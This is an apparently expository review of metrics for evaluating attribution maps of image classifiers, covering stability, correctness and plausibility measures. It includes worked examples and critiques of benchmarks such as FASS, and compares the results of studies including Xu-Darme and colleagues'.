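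In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues treat the attack as an optimisation problem, in which the goal is to find the change that moves the map furthest while staying within a given size and keeping the same top class. They also warn that the answer depends on how distance is measured. In one of their examples, an altered map that was closer to the original by ordinary distance shared only 36% of its top 50 pixels, while a more distant one shared 92%.

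The choice between random and adversarial sampling can change which method looks best. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, tested ten methods on medical images with both adversarial changes and natural corruptions such as JPEG compression. One of their measures compares the regions that two maps highlight, and a score of 1 means the regions are identical. For a ResNet50 network on skin images, SmoothGrad scored 0.78 under adversarial changes, higher than the 0.62 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. Under JPEG compression, Grad-CAM++ scored higher, at 0.83 compared with 0.77 for SmoothGrad.

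But the JPEG result is harder to interpret because compression also lowered the network's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.77. Some of the change in the maps is probably due to changed predictions.

### A classifier with a kink

Keeping the prediction the same doesn't solve the problem either. Take an image with two pixels and the class score

g = max(3x₁, 3x₂)

At (1.01, 1.00) the first pixel is larger, so only tiny changes to that pixel change the score, and the gradient is (3, 0). At (1.00, 1.01) the second pixel is larger, and the gradient is (0, 3). The score is 3.03 at both points.

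The map changes by 3√2 and the image by 0.01√2, so the LIP ratio for this pair is 300. Searching the whole neighbourhood would give ratios approaching 600, because the nearest points with the other gradient are half as far away. The ratio grows without limit as the starting point approaches the line x₁ = x₂, while max-sensitivity stays at about 4.2. Both metrics penalise the gradient for matching the function's behaviour exactly, and both give a constant map a perfect score of 0.

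ReLU networks have many such kinks, since each ReLU has one at zero. The boat classifier that relies on ripples in one photograph and on the horizon in a slightly brighter one would behave similarly. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that first splits on whether a feature is above or below 3. Inputs at 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, and the tree may use entirely different features for each, so a correct explanation has to change abruptly. *ExSum* concludes that stability generally conflicts with correctness, though it adds that abrupt changes make a model harder to understand.

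The kink example also shows that the conflict between stability and correctness depends on what the map measures. If removing a pixel means setting it to 0, the Shapley values are (1.53, 1.50) at the first point and (1.50, 1.53) at the second. These values are also correct, and their LIP ratio is 3, a hundredth of the gradient's. They measure what each pixel contributes when it can be removed entirely, and by that measure the two pixels are almost equal. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which does jump between the two points.

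This fits a result that Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) proved in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*. If nearby inputs usually get similar scores, then methods such as RISE and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, usually give those inputs similar maps. These methods calculate their maps from scores, so the maps stay steady if the score changes slowly. A gradient stays steady only if the slope of the score also changes slowly.

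Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that masking methods can still be less stable than gradients in practice. They attribute LIME's poor results to its patches, which make it particularly sensitive to small changes in the image.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also asked whether we should expect stable explanations of an unstable model. Their answer depends on what the explanation is for. A developer looking for faults probably wants to see every influence on the output, including unstable ones. Someone who wants to learn about the subject of the model, such as a disease, needs an explanation limited to the features the model uses consistently, and that explanation may have to be more stable than the model. This distinction is sensible, but it means that a low LIP, which is desirable for the second user, is a warning sign for the developer because the explanation may omit unstable influences.

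### Comparing the map with the model's own changes

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that a feature-importance map should be allowed to change when the model's behaviour changes. They trained a small network to separate two rings of points and found neighbouring points with the same predicted class whose hidden-layer activations were far apart. Some had activations more like those of the other class.

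They therefore propose three metrics, each the largest ratio over nearby inputs with the same predicted label:

relative input stability = relative change in the map / relative change in the input

relative representation stability = relative change in the map / relative change in a hidden layer

relative output stability = relative change in the map / change in the logits

High values mean instability, despite the metrics' names. Using relative changes removes the dependence on scale, so a method can't improve its score by shrinking its maps. A small minimum value in the denominator prevents division by zero.

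Agarwal and colleagues tested these metrics on tabular data about people's credit, bail and income, not on images. For each of the three datasets, they sampled 100 test cases and made 50 altered copies of each. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on relative representation stability and relative output stability, by an average of 12.7%. Agarwal and colleagues also proved that relative input stability is at most a constant times relative representation stability. The constant depends on how sharply the hidden layer responds to the input.

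The kink shows that these metrics don't fully solve the problem. The score is 3.03 at both points, so if the other classes' scores also stay the same, the denominator of relative output stability falls to its minimum and the correct gradient is rated very unstable. The numerator is also a problem, because it divides by the original map, which contains a zero.

Relative representation stability depends on how the network is built. Suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, change from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01). One network computes 3x₁ and 3x₂ in its hidden layer and returns the larger. Its hidden layer goes from (3.03, 3.00) to (3.00, 3.03), so each unit changes by about 1%. A second network computes 3x₂ and the amount, if any, by which 3x₁ exceeds it, then returns their sum. Its hidden layer goes from (3.00, 0.03) to (3.03, 0), so one unit changes by 100%. For positive pixels, the two networks always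 return the same score and have the same gradient map, but by this metric the map is about seventy times less stable in the first network. Looking inside the model is still reasonable, since the second network's hidden layer does show the switch in which pixel determines the score. However, the tester has to find a layer where that switch is visible.

### Inputs with similar scores

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, want to separate the quality of the explanation method from that of the classifier. Instead of dividing by the model's change, they compare only images that the model itself treats as similar. Two images count as similar if they are within a distance ρ of each other and their scores for the predicted class differ by at most δ. Output similarity-based robustness, or OSR, is the average distance between the original map and the maps of such images:

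OSR(x) = E‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, over similar images x′

Their criticism of random noise is convincing. In one of their tests, the classifier misclassified about half of the images after random changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% when the limit was raised to 0.06. A metric that uses all these images mostly measures how fragile the classifier is.

One way to find similar images is to train a generative adversarial network for each original. A generator produces images, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Extra terms in the training objective control the class and the score. This method requires choosing a generator, a training procedure and a value for δ instead of a noise level.

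Kiourti and colleagues choose a large δ to cover as many similar images as possible, and rely on the requirement that the class stay the same to limit how far the score can move. This weakens the requirement that the scores be similar, which was the point of the definition. The objective as printed also conflicts with the definition, because its score term reaches zero only once the score has fallen by at least δ, which pushes the score away from its original value.

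Even a perfect generator would not exclude the kink, because the kink's two points are close together and have identical scores, so they count as similar for any δ. Yet the correct gradient changes by 4.2 between them. Xu-Darme and colleagues' stability metric, LSS, is another attempt to account for the model's behaviour.

### FASS

The Feature Attribution Stability Suite, or FASS, is a benchmark from April 2026 that applies a simpler filter on a much larger scale. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, keep a pair of images only if the classifier's top class is the same for both. They then compare the maps in three ways and average the results:

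- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and is 1 for identical maps.
- Spearman's coefficient compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels. FASS rescales it to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means no relation.
- The Jaccard overlap takes the top-ranked pixels of each map and divides the number they share by the number that appear in either.

The benchmark covers about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. It applies four attribution methods to four networks and alters the images in five ways: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, extra brightness, random noise and JPEG compression. One of the methods, GradientSHAP, estimates Shapley values from gradients.

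Grad-CAM scored as the most stable method on all three datasets, but the numbers need checking, starting with the share of pairs that pass the filter. The main paper averages this share by type of alteration and by dataset. The averages by alteration are 30.9% for rotation, 34.5% for noise and at most 1% for the other three, which implies 13.5% overall. The averages by dataset are 11.5%, 63.3% and 28.9%, which implies 34.6% overall. The two overall figures should match because every dataset received every alteration.

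The workshop version has the same tables, but the supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* lists the share for all 60 combinations of dataset, network and alteration, which average about 21.4%. The 63.3% figure for ImageNet includes only rotation and noise. With all five alterations, it would be about 25%. The 30.9% figure for rotation counts ImageNet as zero. The correct average is about 49% for rotation and about 56% for noise.

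The near-zero shares are suspicious as well. According to the supplement, fewer than 0.1% of ImageNet photographs keep their label after a 20-pixel shift, extra brightness or JPEG compression, while about 70% keep it after strong noise. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the shift changes the label because it leaves a black border. But rotation also leaves black areas, and 36% to 68% of rotated ImageNet photographs keep their label. The small shares also contradict the paper's statement that even the smallest group contains 553 pairs, since 0.1% of 40,000 photographs is 40. A processing error seems more likely than such fragile networks. The abstract's warning that up to 99% of pairs involve changed predictions depends on these cases.

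The main table of stability scores doesn't match the rest of the paper either. It lists an average of 0.72 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, but the averages given in the text for each of the four networks are between 0.79 and 0.83. In the table below, the first number is the published average and the second is the average of the supplement's scores for rotation and noise, the only alterations for which many pairs remained.

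| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.72 / 0.54 | 0.67 / 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.46 / 0.57 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.43 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.33 / 0.45 | 0.37 / 0.28 | 0.32 / 0.43 |

Grad-CAM still leads, with the highest score in all 24 combinations of network and dataset for rotation and noise. LIME is still last on average, and Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP are tied on CIFAR-10.

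Another of the paper's main findings is that rotation disturbs maps more than noise does for every method and dataset, but on CIFAR-10 noise disturbs Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP more on average. Also, unless the tester turns the second map back before comparing it with the first, a map that follows the object perfectly looks unstable under rotation. The project page, *FASS.app*, lists a step that aligns the two maps, but the paper says that rotation breaks the alignment between them.

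The Spearman values are also easy to misread. They are presumably already rescaled, because the published averages can be reproduced only by using the printed values as they are. Integrated Gradients' value of 0.60 on ImageNet would then be an ordinary correlation of about 0.21, and LIME's 0.58 would be about 0.16. The paper takes LIME's value as a sign that its ranking of features is comparatively well preserved, but a correlation of 0.16 would mean there is almost no relation between the rankings.

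Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse grid smooths out small disturbances, which may be a large part of why it scores highly. They acknowledge that a method with identical but wrong maps would do well on FASS, so the high scores don't show whether smoothing makes Grad-CAM's maps less correct.

The two points of the kink would pass the FASS filter, provided no other class scores above 3.03. The gradient ranks the pixels in opposite order at the two points, so it gets 0 for rank correlation, and 0 for overlap if we compare only the top pixel. A map that always marks the first pixel gets 1 on both. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar propose adding a limit on how much the confidence may change, but this limit wouldn't exclude the pair, because the score doesn't change.

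### Does stability belong to the model or the method?

If how much a map changes depends on both the classifier and the explanation method, it makes little sense to call a classifier's explanations stable without naming the method. Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue this for medical imaging in their July position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They want researchers to test at least two methods before making general claims about stability, and manufacturers to specify the method when they apply for device approval.

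Elangovan and Ting trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. Each network started with features learned from ImageNet. They trained only the final layer for ten rounds, then all layers for another ten. They made maps with Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each cell of a feature map separately. They then compared maps from round 8 with maps from round 19, using 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. Their main measure is the overlap of the highlighted regions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

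| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

Only the top two networks swap places, although Elangovan and Ting describe this as a complete reversal. The experiment also measures something different from LIP or FASS, because it keeps the image the same while the network changes. Since all the network's layers have been learning, a correct map may well need to change too.

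Even the swap is fragile, because it depends on how the classes are weighted. The averages give rare classes more weight, and tuberculosis carries more than half of it with only 4.2% of the test images. That class alone produces InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM. Without the weighting, the lead shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, which Elangovan and Ting class as negligible. A more solid finding is that the method matters much more for some networks than for others. Switching from LayerCAM to Grad-CAM++ lowers unweighted overlap by about 0.16 for InceptionV3 but only about 0.015 for DenseNet201.

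The kink supports their general claim more directly, because the same function and the same pair of images give a LIP ratio of 300 for the gradient and 3 for Shapley values. FASS provides some evidence from real networks. On ImageNet photographs altered by noise, the vision transformer is the most stable of the four networks under Integrated Gradients (0.77, against 0.61 to 0.64 for the others) but the least stable under Grad-CAM (0.82, against 0.88 to 0.92). The ranking doesn't reverse on COCO, where the transformer is the most stable under both methods.

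A stability result also depends on how similarity is measured, so naming the model and the method isn't enough. Elangovan and Ting report the pixel-by-pixel correlation between the two maps as well as their overlap. Under both methods, ResNet50V2 ranks last by overlap but first by correlation.

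## How is plausibility measured, and against whose expectations?

To measure plausibility, a tester needs a record of what people expect. Researchers use maps of where people looked, outlines of the object, annotations by experts, or ratings of finished attribution maps. These references record different things. For example, someone looking freely at a photograph of a family on a boat will probably look at the faces. Asked which part makes it a picture of a boat, the same person would point to the hull, and asked what a classifier is likely to use, they might add the water. Only the last answer is an expectation about the model, and researchers don't ask for it when they collect the most common references.

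### Where people look

A gaze density map usually starts with an eye tracker, which records the points where a viewer's eyes pause. Researchers center a Gaussian on each point, add up the Gaussians for all viewers and divide by the highest value. The width of each Gaussian matches the fovea, the part of the retina that gives sharp vision. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023), for example, the Gaussians have a standard deviation of 21 pixels, or one degree of the visual field.

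Salicon, the dataset Zhukov and colleagues used, tracks viewers' attention with a computer mouse instead of an eye tracker. Sixty people viewed each of 10,000 COCO photographs for five seconds. The image was sharp only around the cursor, which started in the centre. Viewers could move the cursor wherever they wanted to look and were not asked to name anything in the picture.

Zhukov and colleagues think free viewing is good enough, because after the first moments people start interpreting the scene and look at meaningful objects. But a COCO photograph often contains several meaningful objects, and the classifier's label may refer to only one of them.

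Gaze can be a misleading guide to which parts of an image people use, even when they are trying to classify it. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) give several reasons in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*. People recognise the type of scene almost instantly, so they may never look directly at the parts they used to recognise it. Faces attract attention whatever the task. When people search for an object, they also look at likely places where it turns out not to be. A convolutional network processes the whole image, so it does no such search.

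Müller and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with three types of human map: spontaneous gaze during classification, gaze that people deliberately directed at relevant areas, and areas they selected by hand. The hand-selected areas were the most similar to Grad-CAM for photographs of single objects, and spontaneous gaze was the least similar for indoor scenes. For landscapes, all three were equally dissimilar to Grad-CAM. A method's plausibility score therefore depends partly on what the experimenter asked people to do.

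### Outlines and ratings

Boxes and masks, which outline the object named by the label, are easy to obtain because many datasets already include them. In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) collected eight datasets with reference explanations, and for three of them the reference is the outline of the foreground. One of the three contains images of 37 breeds of cats and dogs. Someone explaining why a dog is a beagle would probably point to its ears and coat, but the reference covers the whole dog, so a map of the ears and coat would overlap with only part of it.

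A correct map can also score poorly against an object's outline, because the evidence a model uses may lie outside the object (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026, *SVD-Fusion CAM*). The boat classifier, for example, uses the water.

Expert annotations are also outlines, but the people who draw them know which signs matter for a diagnosis, so these outlines are a better record of what a specialist would look for. They are still not expectations about a model. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) reports that in ChestX-ray14, a widely used set of chest X-rays, a single radiologist drew each box after seeing the name of the finding. Each box therefore marks where the radiologist located a finding that had already been named.

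The most direct way to measure plausibility is to ask people to rate explanations. In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Method* (2021), participants saw maps for misclassified images, one for the wrong label and one for the right label, and rated on a five-point scale whether the explanations were justified. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024), participants rated explanations on several questions. They generally preferred attribution maps to explanations based on named concepts, and rated maps of a ResNet50 network higher than maps of two other networks.

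People rate a map after seeing it, so the rating measures whether the map convinced them, which isn't quite the same as whether it matched what they expected beforehand. Presentation also matters, since the 2024 study suggests that people notice changes in a map less when it is drawn as a heatmap over the photograph.

### Pearson correlation and SIM

Two common metrics compare an attribution map φ with a gaze density map g. The first is the Pearson correlation, which measures whether the two maps rise and fall together. With φ̄ and ḡ as the average values of the maps,

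correlation = Σ (φᵢ − φ̄)(gᵢ − ḡ) / √(Σ (φᵢ − φ̄)² × Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)²)

It runs from −1 to 1. The second metric, the similarity score or SIM, first scales each map so that its values add up to 1. It then takes the smaller of the two values in each cell and adds these up:

SIM = Σ min(φᵢ, gᵢ)

SIM runs from 0, when the maps have no area in common, to 1, when they are identical. An image with only four cells is enough to show that the two metrics can disagree:

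| Map | Values | Correlation with gaze | SIM with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.24, 0.26, 0.26, 0.24 | 0 | 0.80 |

Map A picks out the cell that people looked at most, while map B is almost flat and its small differences have no relation to the gaze map. Correlation ranks A first and SIM ranks B first. Correlation subtracts each map's average and divides by its spread, so it ignores how concentrated the map is. SIM penalises A for putting 0.7 in a cell where the gaze map has only 0.4. A completely flat map, with 0.25 in every cell, also gets a SIM of 0.80, although it contains no information at all. (Its correlation is undefined, because its spread is zero.)

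How often this matters in practice seems to depend on the explanation method. Zhukov and colleagues distorted 50 photographs in four ways and measured the correlation between the two metrics. It was 0.95 to 1.00 for FEM but only 0.43 to 0.79 for Grad-CAM, depending on the distortion and on whether the classifier still got the label right. The choice of metric could therefore change the conclusion of a comparison between methods, especially if Grad-CAM is one of them.

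### The pointing game and other measures of overlap

When the reference is a box or mask, the simplest test is the pointing game. A map scores a hit if its highest value falls inside the region, and the method's score is its share of hits. All other values in the map are ignored. The energy-based pointing game uses all of them:

energy-based score = sum of φᵢ inside the region / sum of φᵢ over the whole image

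Suppose an annotator's box covers the first two cells of the example. Map A scores a hit in the ordinary pointing game. Map B's highest value is in both the second and third cells, so its result depends on how the software breaks ties. The energy-based scores are 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. The gaze map scores 0.7, less than A, because the score is highest when all of a map's importance is inside the box, whether or not people's attention is distributed that way.

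A map can score high more easily when the region is large. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) applies the same ratio to a rough outline of the lungs, after discarding all but the top 20% of the map's values. A map could score well on this measure without highlighting anything near the pneumonia. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, correct for the size of the region by dividing the ratio by the share of the image that the region covers, so a flat map always scores 1. In the four-cell example, B scores 0.5/0.5 = 1 and A scores 1.6, which shows more clearly how poorly B picks out the region.

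A third option is intersection over union (IoU), another name for the Jaccard overlap that FASS uses. It measures the overlap between the reference region and the pixels whose importance is above a cut-off. The choice of cut-off can determine which method scores highest. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared explanations from seven methods with outlines of skin lesions on 500 images. LIME ranked fourth with a cut-off of 0.3 and first with a cut-off of 0.7. Its score was 0.157 both times, but the other methods' scores were lower at the higher cut-off.

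Aksoy's solution is to integrate the IoU over cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95. XRAI, a variant of Integrated Gradients that scores whole regions, scored highest, at 0.18. That is low, even though a perfect map would score only 0.9, the width of the range. The measure still depends on how a method scales its values, although Aksoy calls it threshold-free. For example, squaring every value in a map keeps the pixels in the same order but moves many of them below the cut-offs.

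The pointing game and IoU can also give very different results for the same maps. Zhang and colleagues found correlations between the two ranging from 0.09 to 0.85 for six attribution methods on two networks. On X-ray scans of luggage, Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the box around the prohibited item 70% of the time, but the average IoU was only 0.12. This is expected when a coarse map surrounds a small item. On everyday objects the pattern was reversed, with 22% hits and an IoU of 0.50. This is harder to explain, because a map whose peak usually misses the object shouldn't overlap with it so well.

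### Centre bias

People tend to look at the middle of an image even when the important content is near the edge. In Salicon, the cursor's starting position adds to this bias. Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle, so boxes and masks are often central. A central blob that doesn't depend on the classifier can therefore score well against any of these references.

Organs are in nearly the same place in every patient, so position alone can account for part of a localisation score on medical images. To test how much, Qiu turned each attribution map into a box and made three others of the same size: one shifted, one placed at random, and one fixed at the centre of the image. For each finding, he compared the original box with whichever of the three scored best.

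On ChestX-ray14, boxes from class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, reached an IoU of at least 0.1 in 48% of cases, averaged over eight findings. The best relocated boxes, which kept the size of the originals but not their position, reached it in 37%. Grad-CAM's boxes reached it in 53% of cases, and their best relocated counterparts in 36%. Most of the apparent agreement with radiologists would therefore remain if the map had determined only the size of the box. For an enlarged heart, a relocated box succeeded every time under one of the overlap measures, so success on that finding isn't evidence of a good map. The two methods reliably beat the relocated boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings.

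The difference between Grad-CAM and class activation mapping may be mostly an artefact of how the boxes are drawn. Chapagai and colleagues show that on networks of this design, Grad-CAM is the same as class activation mapping with the negative values set to zero. Qiu draws each box around the values in the upper half of the map's range. Negative values extend that range downwards, which lowers the cut-off and enlarges the box. Consistent with this, the boxes from class activation mapping had a median size of 5.9 times the radiologist's box, compared with 2.8 times for Grad-CAM.

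### Agreement with radiologists

Chapagai and colleagues measured how often attribution maps and experts point to the same place. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital and others. One group of radiologists had outlined 520 findings on X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and a separate group had marked the most representative point of each.

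| | Points inside the outline |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 88.8% |
| Grad-CAM, convolutional network | 57.5% |
| Grad-CAM, vision transformer | 38.1% |

The rate at which radiologists agree with each other is the more useful target, since a map can hardly be expected to agree with them more often than that. Both networks fall well short of it. For the transformer, part of the gap may come from Grad-CAM. The concentration of its maps on the chest correlated only weakly with that of LIME and SHAP maps (0.08 to 0.22), while LIME and SHAP correlated much more strongly with each other (0.51 to 0.62).

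The results also vary widely between findings. At the hospital where the convolutional network was trained, its maps pointed to an enlarged heart 96% of the time. On X-rays from Vietnam, they pointed to thickening of the lung's lining 5% of the time. Qiu's relocated boxes suggest that the 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a map can easily land on the heart without identifying it.

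Experts also differ in how they draw outlines. Qiu compared the outlines that two groups of radiologists made for the Stanford images. Both groups had the same instructions, but one group's outlines were typically only 68% as large as the other's. When Qiu treated the smaller outlines as the prediction and the larger ones as the reference, the radiologists beat relocated boxes on seven of eight findings by IoU. With the roles swapped, they beat them on only four. Attribution methods beat the boxes on two or three findings for the same images, so the experts still did better. But one group's outlines are an unreliable standard for judging small differences between methods, because those differences could depend on which radiologists drew them.

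### Expectations depend on the question

According to a proposal from November 2025, people look at the same map with different questions in mind. It sorts these questions by reference frame ("why this class?" or "why this class and not that one?") and by granularity, or level of detail ("why a husky?" or "why a dog?").

The map a viewer expects depends on the question. For "why a car?", a viewer might expect the wheels and body to stand out. For "why a sports car and not a convertible?", the roof matters most, and the wheels are irrelevant because both have them. An outline of the whole car is the same for both questions, so a map that marks only the roof would have a low IoU with it, even if the roof was what the viewer wanted to know about.

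Attribution methods can be used to answer "why a sports car rather than a convertible?" by explaining the difference between the two scores, S(sports car) − S(convertible). For the plain gradient, this gives the gradient for one class minus the gradient for the other, as long as the signs are kept. The same holds for Grad-CAM before it sets negative totals to zero. For a broader question such as "why a car?", the method explains the sum of the scores for all car classes.

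Comparing the maps for two classes is informative only if the maps differ. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, found that many widely used methods produce nearly identical maps for different classes, across several convolutional networks and datasets. Subtracting one such map from the other leaves either almost nothing or a fainter copy of the same map. FEM ignores the class altogether, so it can't be used for this comparison.

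The 2025 proposal includes a metric for each type of question. For example, if the question is "why a car and not a truck?", hiding the highlighted area should lower the scores for cars and raise those for trucks. In tests with ten attribution methods, four classifiers and three datasets, maps scored higher on questions about broad groups than on questions about single classes. The proposal concludes from this that groups are easier to explain, but each metric averages different changes in score, so their values aren't directly comparable.

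These scores give only weak support to the argument about users, because they all come from hiding parts of images and running the classifiers again. No one judged whether a map answered their question. The groups also come from WordNet, a database that sorts words by meaning, rather than from users, and some combine neighbouring categories so that each group contains at least five classes. Viewers' expectations probably depend on the question they have in mind, but testing that would require asking people different questions about the same image and recording which areas they choose.

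## Do the metrics agree when they score the same explanations?

Metrics can be compared fairly only if they score the same explanations of the same classifier. Xu-Darme and colleagues compared ten metrics this way: two for stability, six for correctness and two for plausibility. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet50 on Salicon, whose photographs come with gaze density maps. They explained its decisions on 50 test photographs using Grad-CAM, FEM, ML-FEM, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation.

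They also scored two dummy explanations that don't use the classifier. Both are 7-by-7 grids enlarged to the size of the photograph. Fake-CAM has a 0 in the top left corner and a 1 everywhere else, and CB-CAM (centre-biased CAM) has a 1 in the middle and a 0 everywhere else.

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues introduced Fake-CAM in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) to expose flaws in average drop and average increase, the two metrics that use a map to dim the image. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, with a ResNet50 network, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.4%, compared with 8.6% for Score-CAM, the best real method, and 33% for Grad-CAM. Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM also beat the real methods on average increase for all six networks they tried, but in their results Score-CAM did better on two.

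### How near is a nearby image?

Four of the ten metrics need slightly altered copies of each photograph, and Xu-Darme and colleagues made 50 per photograph in two ways. Uniform copies have random noise added in all directions. To make adversarial copies, they picked a random target distance from the original, changed three pixels at random so that the copies would differ, and repeatedly subtracted the gradient of the class score until they reached that distance. Subtracting the gradient lowers the score quickly, so these copies show where the classifier is unstable.

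The limit on the distance was 250, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 255. That is about as much as switching one colour of one pixel from full to zero. Uniform noise spreads the change over all 196,608 colour values of a 256-by-256 photograph, which comes to roughly half a brightness level each. (The uniform copies were 306 away on average, which is over the limit. Rounding to whole brightness levels lengthens the change, but only to about 280.)

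The other correctness metrics change the images much more. Blacking out half of the pixels for the deletion test moved the photographs a distance of about 39,000, and the masks for average drop moved them 27,000 to 52,000. Xu-Darme and colleagues prefer short distances because they avoid strange images and test the classifier where the map is supposed to describe it.

### Turning a map into a prediction

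Their new metrics treat the map as part of a simple linear model of the classifier, the local surrogate. Let g(x) be the score of the class predicted for the original photograph, and φ(x) the map. The surrogate built at x predicts the score of another image z as

E(z; x) = g(x) + Σᵢ φᵢ(x) × (zᵢ − xᵢ)

The surrogate starts from the known score at x and adds, for each pixel, the map's value times the change in that pixel. In a ReLU network, the score is linear between kinks, so the surrogate is exact until the next kink if the map is the plain gradient.

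The Causal Local Explanation metric, or CLE, is the surrogate's average error on the nearby copies x′:

CLE(x) = mean of |E(x′; x) − g(x′)|

Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018) introduced CLE in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* for linear explanations like LIME's. They wanted to reject explanations whose weights are all zero. Such an explanation gives the right score at x, because its constant term equals g(x), but it gives no reason for that score and can be badly wrong at x′. Infidelity squares the same error that CLE uses.

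An unstable classifier is hard to predict, so Xu-Darme and colleagues also divide the error by how much the score changed. They call the result Local Relative Correctness, or LRC:

LRC(x) = mean of |E(x′; x) − g(x′)| / (|g(x′) − g(x)| + η²)

The constant η is there to keep the denominator away from zero.

Their stability metric, Local Surrogate Stability or LSS, builds one surrogate at x and another at x′ and compares their predictions at the midpoint m:

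LSS(x) = max of |E(m; x) − E(m; x′)| / ‖x − x′‖

Unlike LIP, LSS does not penalize the correct gradient for jumping at the kink in the classifier g = max(3x₁, 3x₂). LIP, which divides the change in the map by the change in the image, was 300 for the points (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01). At their midpoint, (1.005, 1.005), the surrogate from the first point, with the map (3, 0), predicts 3.03 − 3 × 0.005 = 3.015. The surrogate from the second point, with the map (0, 3), also predicts 3.015, so LSS is 0 for this pair.

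However, this pair of points gives a 0 to wrong maps too. With an all-zero map, both surrogates predict 3.03. If we swap the two gradients, so that each point gets the wrong one, both predict 3.045. LSS separates these maps only when it searches the whole neighbourhood for the worst pair:

| Map | LSS for this pair | LSS for the worst pair nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient | 0 | 2.1 |
| All zeros | 0 | 3.0 |
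| Gradients swapped | 0 | 4.2 |

This ranking is sensible, and unlike LIP, the correct gradient's 2.1 doesn't grow as the starting point approaches the kink.

Writing out the difference between the two surrogates explains the zeros:

E(m; x) − E(m; x′) = Σᵢ ½(φᵢ(x) + φᵢ(x′)) × (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) − (g(x′) − g(x))

LSS measures how well the average of the two maps predicts the change in the score, which makes it closer to a correctness metric than to a stability metric. The maps appear only as this average, so LSS doesn't measure how different they are.

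### The scores

The table gives two numbers each for LIP, LSS and CLE, the first for uniform copies and the second for adversarial ones. Lower values are better in the first five columns, and higher values are better in the last three.

| Method | LIP | LSS | CLE | Deletion | Average drop | Average increase | Gaze correlation | Gaze SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.01 / 1.79 | 0.00 / 0.59 | 0.00 / 0.15 | 13.94 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
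| FEM | 6.43 / 58.38 | 0.59 / 1.30 | 0.18 / 0.30 | 14.24 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| ML-FEM | 1.86 / 8.20 | 0.09 / 0.63 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 13.07 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Plain gradient | 0.64 / 10.51 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.11 | 5.84 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.90 / 8.99 | 0.00 / 0.24 | 0.00 / 0.11 | 5.23 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.99 / 38.77 | 0.00 / 0.59 | 0.00 / 0.15 | 3.81 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
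| Guided backpropagation | 9.05 / 26.35 | 0.21 / 1.29 | 0.05 / 0.18 | 6.09 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.00 / 0.00 | 3.70 / 3.18 | 1.55 / 0.68 | 24.29 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| CB-CAM | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.61 / 1.42 | 0.18 / 0.31 | 15.88 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

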